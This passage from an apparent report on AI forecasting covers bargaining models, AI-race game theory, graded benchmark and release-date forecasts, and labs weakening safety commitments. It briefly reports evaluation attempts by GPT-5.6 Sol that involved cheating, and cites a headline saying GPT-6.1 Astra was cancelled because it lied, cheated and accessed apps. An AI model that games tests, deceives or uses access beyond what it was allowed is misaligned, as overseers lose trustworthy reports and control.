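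Actors with several offers accept the one that changes their position least. In this example, the security agencies move from 100 to about 77 and the lab from 70 to about 65, both towards the president, who stays at 40. The weighted average falls to 41.5, and the next round starts from the new positions.

The result is a point on a scale, while most forecasting questions ask for a yes or a no. To predict whether the government will tighten its controls, the forecaster must also know where the current rule falls on that scale. A forecast of 41.5 means tighter controls if the current rule is at 30, but looser controls if it is at 60.

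### How the bargaining model performed

In the best-known test, which took place inside the CIA, former agency analyst Stanley Feder used one of Bueno de Mesquita's models more than 1,200 times and found it accurate 90% of the time. The CIA's questions included whether the Italian government would fall over wage indexing and who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran. The analysts who supplied the data also predicted the direction of the outcome correctly about 90% of the time, but Feder found that the model predicted the exact outcome in about 60% of cases, twice as often as the analysts.

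Tetlock, in *Reading tarot on K Street*, was impressed that Bueno de Mesquita tracked his accuracy but doubted that the 90% meant much, because a forecaster in Phoenix can do as well by always predicting no rain. He added that beating individual experts is easy, since averaging their forecasts is usually enough. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green objected that the model and the analysts had done equally well. That is true of the 90% figure, but they differed in how often their forecasts were exactly right.

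Bueno de Mesquita answered that the CIA's questions were difficult and controversial. They may have been, but that doesn't show how often a forecast of "no change" would have been right. If that forecast would have been right 85% of the time, the model made a third fewer errors; at 95%, the model made twice as many. Outsiders can't make the comparison because the CIA hasn't declassified even the years of the forecasts.

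Decisions by the European Union allow a better test, because researchers recorded the positions, influence and interest of the member states on 162 issues. The political scientist Christopher Achen found that the weighted average did about as well as any of the more elaborate models, or better. Bueno de Mesquita then tested his newest model on the same data:

| Mean error, in percentage points | New model | Weighted average |
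|---|---|---|
| All 162 issues | 22.8 | 22.5 |
| 37 issues with no earlier EU position | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| 9 issues with complete data | 8.9 | 11.8 |

The new model did better on the issues he considered suitable for it, but there were only nine of these, and the bargaining stage did not improve mean accuracy over the whole set. Most of the accuracy seems to come from knowing what each party wants and how much it cares. That partly supports the view that conduct is predictable, since a planner can do this step on a spreadsheet. Still, an error of 22 points is large. In the chip example, it would widen the first estimate to a range of 21 to 65, which covers both a loose rule and a strict one.

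Scholz and colleagues found problems in the bargaining stage. They reproduced much of a published example about the date for European car-emission standards, in which countries wanted delays of four to ten years. Bueno de Mesquita's published forecasts were 8.35 and 9.05 years, and the actual delay was 8.83. The weighted average of the same inputs is 7.4 years, so modelling the bargaining improved the forecast in this case, although he published the example after the outcome was known.

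In the rebuilt version, however, the forecast never settled, moving between 7.4 and 9.9 years over eight rounds. Changing one arbitrary setting, the probability that a rival left alone will keep its position, moved some countries into a different kind of outcome. Scholz and colleagues also failed to reproduce a second published example and concluded that it was too early to build on the model.

### The race to build the first AI

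Some incentive models deal directly with AI labs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more to winning than skimping on safety does.

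A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the benefit is ε × se ÷ μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1 ÷ n, so the cost is ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

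s = μ ÷ (en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The formula implies that safety falls as the number of teams grows and as enmity increases. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
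|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge generally makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. An exception is the case with two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, where the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

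In the model, when everyone's capability is known, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The model doesn't include promises, but a forecaster who believes it should expect labs to keep safety commitments that slow them down while they are far ahead, and to weaken those commitments when a rival catches up. The forecaster should also expect commitments that barely slow a lab down to last, since breaking them gains little in the race.

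People in an experiment behaved partly as the race model suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Unsafe choices reflected early momentum, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and attitudes to risk. The role of momentum fits the race model poorly, because teams in that model make a single calculated choice.

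Other race models start from different assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes many steps, and unsafe teams move faster and save money but bear the risk themselves, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model one team's disaster is a disaster for all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects racing to encourage secrecy, but the models differ on what secrecy does. Armstrong and colleagues generally find less danger when teams know less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. A forecaster who learns that labs have become more secretive would therefore expect more caution under Armstrong and colleagues' model and less under Fudenberg and Koh's.

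### Game theorists against role-players

Incentive models help only if people can turn knowledge of incentives into correct predictions. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested this on six real conflicts with the names disguised. Forecasters chose the most likely decision from a short list. Game theorists were right 37% of the time, and students using their own judgment were right 28% of the time. When students instead acted out the roles of the people in each conflict, the decisions they reached matched the real ones 64% of the time.

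*Assessing Game Theory* (J. Scott Armstrong, 2002) left out one of the six cases because it involved no interaction between opposing parties. For the other five, 28% of game theorists' forecasts were right, which was no better than chance, compared with 61% of forecasts from role-play.

Some commentators suspected that Green had picked conflicts unsuited to game theory. He therefore added three of the kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to forecast: a dispute over an employee's pay grade, a telephone company takeover and a quarrel between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, gives the combined results for eight conflicts:

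| Method | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | – | 28% |
| Students' own judgment | 354 | 31% |
| Game theorists | 101 | 31% |
| Students' role-play | 105 | 62% |

Before seeing any results, 77 academics, students and practitioners guessed that game theorists would be right half the time and role-players 40% of the time. Game theorists got six of eight forecasts right on the water dispute and none of seven on the takeover. Neither experience nor extra time made them more accurate. The most common role-play outcome was correct in seven of the eight conflicts.

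*Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and also found that experts using their own judgment did little better than novices.

These results count against the idea that visible incentives make decisions easy to foresee. The game theorists read descriptions of what each party wanted and still did barely better than chance. But Green had no evidence that they built formal models, so his study tested their judgment more than it tested game theory. He also didn't compare their forecasts with a forecast of "no change", and he used only eight conflicts.

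One possible explanation is that game theorists overestimate how well others reason. Tetlock describes a *Financial Times* contest in which readers chose a number between 0 and 100, trying to guess two-thirds of the average choice. If everyone reasons perfectly, the answer is 0, but the winning number was about 18. Bueno de Mesquita replies that readers had a reason to avoid 0 because they wanted to win a prize without too many ties.

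Role-players don't have to assume perfect reasoning, because they react to each other. In the 1990s a New Zealand electricity company, Contact Energy, had its executives act as its competitors in a new market. The executives ignored the results because they were so far from what they believed, but a manager later told Green that the exercise had predicted what happened. AI forecasters could have people play, for example, a lab that finds a dangerous capability, a rival two months behind and a regulator deciding whether to step in.

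### Choosing the incentives

Critics can say that incentives explain everything after the event. An analyst can say that a lab kept a safety promise against its commercial interest because it valued its reputation, or broke the promise because it valued its market share, without having predicted which it would do. Bueno de Mesquita accepts this difference between explanation and prediction, and points to hundreds of forecasts that he and others published before the outcomes. His comparison on political regimes is weaker evidence because, although he used only data from 1980, he built the model almost three decades later, when he knew how the Cold War had ended.

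The race model similarly lets forecasters choose their inputs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries. An analyst could enter all 72 as teams or only the three she thinks can win. With e = 1, μ = 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 97% for 72 teams and 33% for three. Forecasters can guard against this by publishing their inputs with the forecast, so that nobody can adjust them later.

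Forecasting is also harder when only a few people make the decision, as is often the case. In the chip example, the president has 40% of the total weight. If experts misjudge his position by 30 points, the weighted average shifts by 12. The bargaining model often uses the weighted median, which shifts by the full 30 because he holds the median position. A president who changes his mind after one conversation can therefore ruin the forecast. Bueno de Mesquita allows for random shocks, such as the unexpected death of a key figure, by rerunning the model with altered inputs. This helps estimate how much a shock would change the outcome, but it doesn't predict when one will happen.

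Defenders can reply that even powerful people have limited options. A president needs officials to write rules, and a chief executive needs investors to pay for the next model. These limits make extreme outcomes less likely, but they don't help forecasters predict a close decision between two feasible options.

Finally, some people at AI labs say they care more about safety than profit. Bueno de Mesquita describes the decision-maker in his models as "cold, calculating, and self-interested" and admits that not everyone always behaves that way. An analyst can still include values, by entering what the lab wants as its position or by lowering e in the race model, but the forecast then depends on how sincere she thinks the lab is. In the race model with five teams, μ = 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 60% at e = 1, 20% at e = 0.5 and zero at e = 0.4 or below.

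Nobody can directly measure how much a lab puts winning ahead of acting responsibly, and public statements are poor evidence of it, since a lab that only wants to win also benefits from appearing responsible. A forecaster learns more when a lab gives something up, such as by delaying a profitable product when no law requires it and a rival is close behind.

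## How accurate forecasts of technical milestones have been

Forecasters have made numerical predictions about AI benchmarks since at least 2019, and enough of their questions have resolved to test whether capability trends make milestones predictable. Most forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, some slightly and some by years of progress. Forecasts of computing power and research output tended to be too high.

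### Early benchmark forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind. Its forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool per question. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

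*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that a crowd of forecasters expected the record on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, the crowd expected 57% and the best model reached 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the crowd's distributions. Progress on a video benchmark was slightly faster than expected, while progress in resisting deliberately altered images was slower.

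The MATH error was so large because Minerva's developers published the model's 50.3% score on the day the question closed. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Extrapolating from earlier scores would also have missed the jump from 7% to 50%.

More effort did not help much. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. They gave about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3% by then, but models reached that score in 2022. Part of Hypermind's error may come from its software, which limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions.

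In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. His *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* describes an hour-long exercise in which his research group listed possible sources of improvement. According to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again gave almost no chance to the MMLU result. Two questions are too few to show that anyone is well calibrated. But Steinhardt also named most of the causes of the improvement in his published reasoning, although he forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

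The Metaculus AI Progress tournament asked about a wider range of measures. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no bias over the whole set, because errors in different categories cancelled:

| Category | Direction of the crowd's error |
|---|---|
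| Benchmark scores | Too low |
| Computing power | Too high |
| Number of publications | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

The crowd's average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. Forecasts looking about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those looking less than a year ahead.

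The errors on computing power may be only weak evidence against the view that AI's inputs grow predictably. As Prieto points out, some of these questions were about a ranking of supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, not for AI. The number of new papers over six months may also depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

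The largest test of individual forecasters ran from June to October 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that happened:

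| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' 2.3% on the Olympiad has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

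Steinhardt found an early sign of the problem in the first round, when superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time those forecasts were due, and another model reached 69.6% within a year. Superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round, but they still expected lower scores than the experts did.

The experts' better results on AI may reflect optimism about their own field rather than a better understanding of the technology. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Experts predicted that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured directly from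 the air, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group was no more accurate than a simple rule that always predicted no change or one that continued the current trend.

The mix of questions explains much of this. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen. If an event has a 3% chance, a forecast of 0% scores slightly better than a well-informed forecast of 3% when the event does not happen, and much worse when it does. But with 20 independent questions like this, there is a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that none of the events will happen. Other questions were about slow-moving quantities, where it is hard to improve on last year's trend. A forecast of "no change" must have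 failed on the four AI outcomes in the table, but those were only about a tenth of the questions.

The median of people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that it was also more accurate than predicting no change, but it was no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. This supports extrapolating AI trends, although the comparison also covers energy and weapons.

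The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so the scores don't help a planner decide whether to trust the worried forecasters or the unworried ones about the long term.

### The expert panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, giving them a starting figure of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

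On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the public's median forecast and was within 20 minutes of the experts'.

The panel's error resembles the choice of fitting window described earlier. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and 31 December requires a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's first estimate of the trend. With a four-month doubling time, the same starting point gives:

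1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) = 6.4 hours

Benjamin Todd, also on the panel, predicted 6 hours. Even if the horizon had doubled only every seven months after METR's May result, it would have reached about 6.7 hours by the end of the year.

Later assessments left the true figure unclear. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still considered the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress. It also saw the model make poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task.

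Later that month METR (2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). If the horizon doubles every four months, that gap equals about 18 months of progress.

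The latest estimates of the 80% horizon differ just as much. Naam's extrapolation from other benchmarks puts it at 26.7 hours on 1 September, nearly eight times the experts' median for December. In October Todd still thought his forecast of 6 hours was on track. Either figure would mean the experts' median was too low, but by very different amounts.

The panel had made a larger error on programming a few months earlier. In a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

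However, a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, although together they had solved three. A forecast of 14% meant about two problems, and only three problems separated a 2026 forecast from a 2030 one.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each have a $1 million prize. The most optimistic quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and the most pessimistic quarter at 30% or less.

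On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

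Alpöge found the proof while working with Anthropic's model Claude. He describes guiding the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). His account fits the panel's wording, "substantially assist", better than it would fit a question about AI solving a problem alone.

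On a yes-or-no basis the 60% forecast earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but this ignores when the experts expected the event. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over 15 years works out at about 6% a year:

1 − (1 − 0.06)^15 ≈ 0.60

That leaves a 7 or 8% chance of success by November 2026. Experts who thought a solution was more likely in the 2030s than in the 2020s would have given an even lower chance.

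Other forecasts were further off. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off". He dates the first such solution to September 2026, when OpenAI published its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to forecast progress like this. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

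Todd explains that he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very difficult mathematics, were rising quickly, but every problem on it already had an answer. A forecaster who extended the trend still had to judge whether the same skill would work on unsolved problems.

### How Todd ranks the forecasters

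In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, though only slightly.

The panel's recent answers fit this ranking less well. In spring 2026, superforecasters and experts gave nearly the same forecast for the year-end time horizon, and the date by which superforecasters expected models to handle eight-hour tasks was two years earlier than the experts' date. Over nine months, superforecasters' average forecast of how much AI will affect society by 2040 rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for experts. The superforecasters' large errors in the 2022 tournament may therefore be a poor guide to how the accuracy of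 the two groups' current forecasts will compare.

Todd's own numerical forecasts were mixed. In August 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but he puts the actual score at 53% at the end of 2025. The institute's figure is 33%, and the two may differ because the platform changes its problems over time.

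His other three forecasts, on the time horizon, AI's share of work tasks and company revenue, have stayed within his stated ranges so far. Only his revenue forecast may have been too optimistic. He predicted that leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by then, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

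Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months will take six to 18 months. The same ratio turns a two-year forecast into a range of two to six years, which is too wide for most plans. The rule is also hard to test, because leaders rarely state probabilities or say what would count as success.

The leaders' forecasts look worse under stricter grading. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent public predictions by September 2026 and counted only one, an Olympiad gold medal, as correct. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about leaders' forecasts in general.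 It also grades a prediction that comes true three months late the same as one that never comes true.

### Errors of timing

So far, forecasters have been wrong much more often about when AI would reach a milestone than about whether it would. The Hypermind crowd expected models to pass 50% on MATH, and Todd expected them to master FrontierMath, but both thought it would take years longer than it did. The table compares some of the clearest cases.

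| Milestone | Forecaster | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on MATH | Hypermind crowd, 2021 | Nearly 4 years | 10 months |
| Near-perfect score on FrontierMath | Todd, 2025 | Over 5 years | 13 months |
| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Panel experts, 2025 | 5 years | Weeks |
| 3-hour time horizon at 80% | Panel's public members, 2026 | 8 months | Under 3 weeks |
| A famous unsolved mathematical problem | AI researchers, 2024 | About 29 years | Under 2 years |

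These errors matter most to people whose plans need a long lead time. A school system that expected AI to master a subject in 2030 loses most of its preparation time if models do so in 2026, even though it correctly predicted what would happen. The same forecast would have served someone well if they were only deciding whether to prepare at all.

Forecasts that were wrong about whether something would happen at all are harder to find, partly because a question has to close before anyone can grade it. Direct air capture is close to an example, since its output was a small fraction of what either group forecast. The closest example in AI is the slow progress on altered images, but models did improve there too.

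### Whether forecasters can correct for the bias

Bringing every date forward would not reliably correct forecasts of AI benchmarks, even if they are usually too slow. Dividing the expected wait by five would have been about right for MATH and FrontierMath, but it would still have put the mathematical breakthrough about four years too late and the LiveCodeBench Pro result almost a year too late. The table also consists of large errors. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in the 2025 survey were close on most benchmarks, and dividing those waits by five would have made the forecasts too early. The scenario *AI 2027* was already too fast. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), measured progress was at about 65% and later 75% of the scenario's pace.

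Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI scientists gave dates for 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, looking back after the release of ChatGPT, judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Prieto cites a 2021 review of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak signs that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. Anyone checking for bias in 2021 would have found no good reason to predict earlier dates, shortly before Minerva exceeded forecasts.

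Correcting the cause of an error seems to work better than adjusting the answer. Todd identifies two causes of his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated percentage points as equal steps. On a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to rise from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%, but he had been expecting something closer to 10% to 12% in that time. (This holds only for low scores, since a score of 60% cannot double.) Todd says he had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. He is grading himself on a few questions, but Steinhardt's group also did well after it stopped relying on intuition and listed what could make the next model better.

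Forecasters can also widen their ranges. Steinhardt and the tournament's experts had almost the same median for the 2024 MATH score, about 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave a 7% chance to a score above 97.5% and a 15% chance to one above 95%. Steinhardt attributes his wider range to practice, because most beginners don't realise how wide a 95% range has to be. A wide range would have protected the Hypermind crowd from its worst error, but a planner learns little from hearing only that a score will be between 10% and 60%.

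Any correction should also depend on what is being forecast. Forecasters underestimated AI mostly on tests with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. These errors would give a hospital good evidence for bringing forward its date for AI-assisted hacking, but not its date for replacing administrative staff.

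The persuasion tournament's next group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. This is a hybrid question, since the answer depends on both AI progress and what Bostrom decides to say.

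## How accurate forecasts of lab competition and safety commitments have been

Forecasters have published far fewer gradeable predictions about AI labs than about benchmarks, and most of the ones about labs concern release dates. Predictions about safety promises usually lack a probability or a deadline. In 2026, labs slowed down several times in ways that a simple race model would not predict, and nobody seems to have published a dated forecast of these slowdowns.

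### The gap between the leading labs

Forecasting from competition requires knowing how close the competitors are. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a fictional leading company whose rivals were 3 to 9 months behind in late 2025. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the real lead among the top American labs was 0 to 2 months. If time horizons double every six months, a lead of 3 to 9 months makes the leader's horizon 1.4 to 2.8 times as long as the runner-up's, while a two-month lead makes it only 1.26 times as long.

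The scenario's fictional leader concentrated on AI that speeds up AI research, so each improvement would help it make the next. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that in late 2025 AI was helping a lot with programming but much less with the rest of research, so the forecast may have been early rather than wrong. But the labs still seemed close a year later. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

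This grade is rough, because the scenario gave no probability for the lead and its authors graded themselves. They also didn't name the company they thought was ahead. One reader objected that no lab leads overall any more, because different labs lead in different areas.

An error in forecasting how far ahead the leading lab is also leads to errors in forecasting safety. In the race model described earlier, labs cut safety when a rival is close, so someone who had used the scenario's lead in that model would have expected too much caution.

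### Release dates for GPT-5 and GPT-6

The easiest release question was whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 in 2023. The crowd's final forecast in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* (2023) was 2.27%, and its Brier score was 0.0005. OpenAI had taken 33 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and GPT-4 was two months old when the question opened. OpenAI's chief executive had also denied that work on GPT-5 had begun. Skill made almost no difference on this question, and one participant's page on the RAND Forecasting Initiative shows a score within 0.0002 of the crowd's.

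Forecasters did worse once a release seemed near. On a podcast in April 2024, the investor David Sacks repeated rumours that GPT-5 would arrive any day, week or month. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that grades the podcast's predictions, marks this one wrong because the model took another 15 months. In September 2024, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 43% chance of a release before February 2025 and 62% before March (*By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called*). GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025.

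The traders may have been closer than that suggests. OpenAI released a very large model in February 2025 but named it GPT-4.5. Under the market's rules, a model with a different name counted only if OpenAI made clear that it was the one everyone had been expecting, so forecasting GPT-5's release date partly meant forecasting what OpenAI would call its models.

*When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) put the same question to forecasters on Metaculus, and eventually more than 1,200 took part. Their last median forecast was 14 August 2025, one week after the actual announcement. But they could revise their forecasts until then, and by that time the release was plainly close. Their baseline score, which covers the whole period the question was open, was only 7.0. Spreading probability evenly earns a score of zero, and scores well above 100 are possible.

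GPT-6, by contrast, came earlier than forecasters expected. *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) gave a median release date of 9 March 2027 across 16 forecasters, with the middle half of their probability between late September 2026 and mid-December 2027. A few weeks later the median had moved to 27 May 2027. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, before the middle range of both forecasts.

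| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected release | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Sacks | GPT-5 within weeks or months | About a year too early |
| September 2024 | Manifold traders | GPT-5 in mid-February 2025 | 6 months too early |
| August 2025 | Metaculus crowd | GPT-5 on 14 August 2025 | 1 week too late |
| About October 2025 | Metaculus crowd | GPT-6 on 9 March 2027 | 6 months too late |
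| About November 2025 | Metaculus crowd | GPT-6 on 27 May 2027 | Over 8 months too late |

These errors are smaller than the worst ones on benchmarks, and they aren't all in the same direction. The simple rule that each new generation takes as long as the last one also had mixed results. After GPT-4, the rule gives December 2025 for GPT-5, which is four months after its actual release but closer than either Sacks or the Manifold traders came. GPT-5 took 29 months, so the rule then gives January 2028 for GPT-6, which is 16 months too late.

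Competition could explain why GPT-6 came sooner. Lifland and Kokotajlo had already noticed labs releasing models more often, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes OpenAI's pace by September 2026 as "breakneck". But forecasters did not agree beforehand on the effect of competition. The only factor Metaculus users listed on the GPT-5 question was a breakout by rival models such as Gemini and Claude, which they expected to delay GPT-5. In a close race, a lab might hurry a model out to keep its customers, or it might wait until the model is good enough to deserve a new number.

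### Who predicted that labs would weaken their promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House about testing, security and disclosure. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American labs promised to maintain and follow safety frameworks with risk thresholds that trigger specific safeguards. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, called it unclear how forceful such commitments would be without legislation. This doubt was reasonable, but it was not a forecast, because no outcome could have shown it to be wrong.

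Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht went further in July 2024, predicting that companies would easily discard their scaling policies once these became inconvenient, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. They reasoned that the investors and computing providers who fund frontier training runs, which cost billions of dollars, would not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Even a lab that initially cared about safety would then have to act like a profit-maximiser to stay at the frontier.

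Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is the best test of this prediction because it contained the strongest promise. Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

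Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not bind itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave as another reason the great pressure on staff to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because finding that it had could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result.

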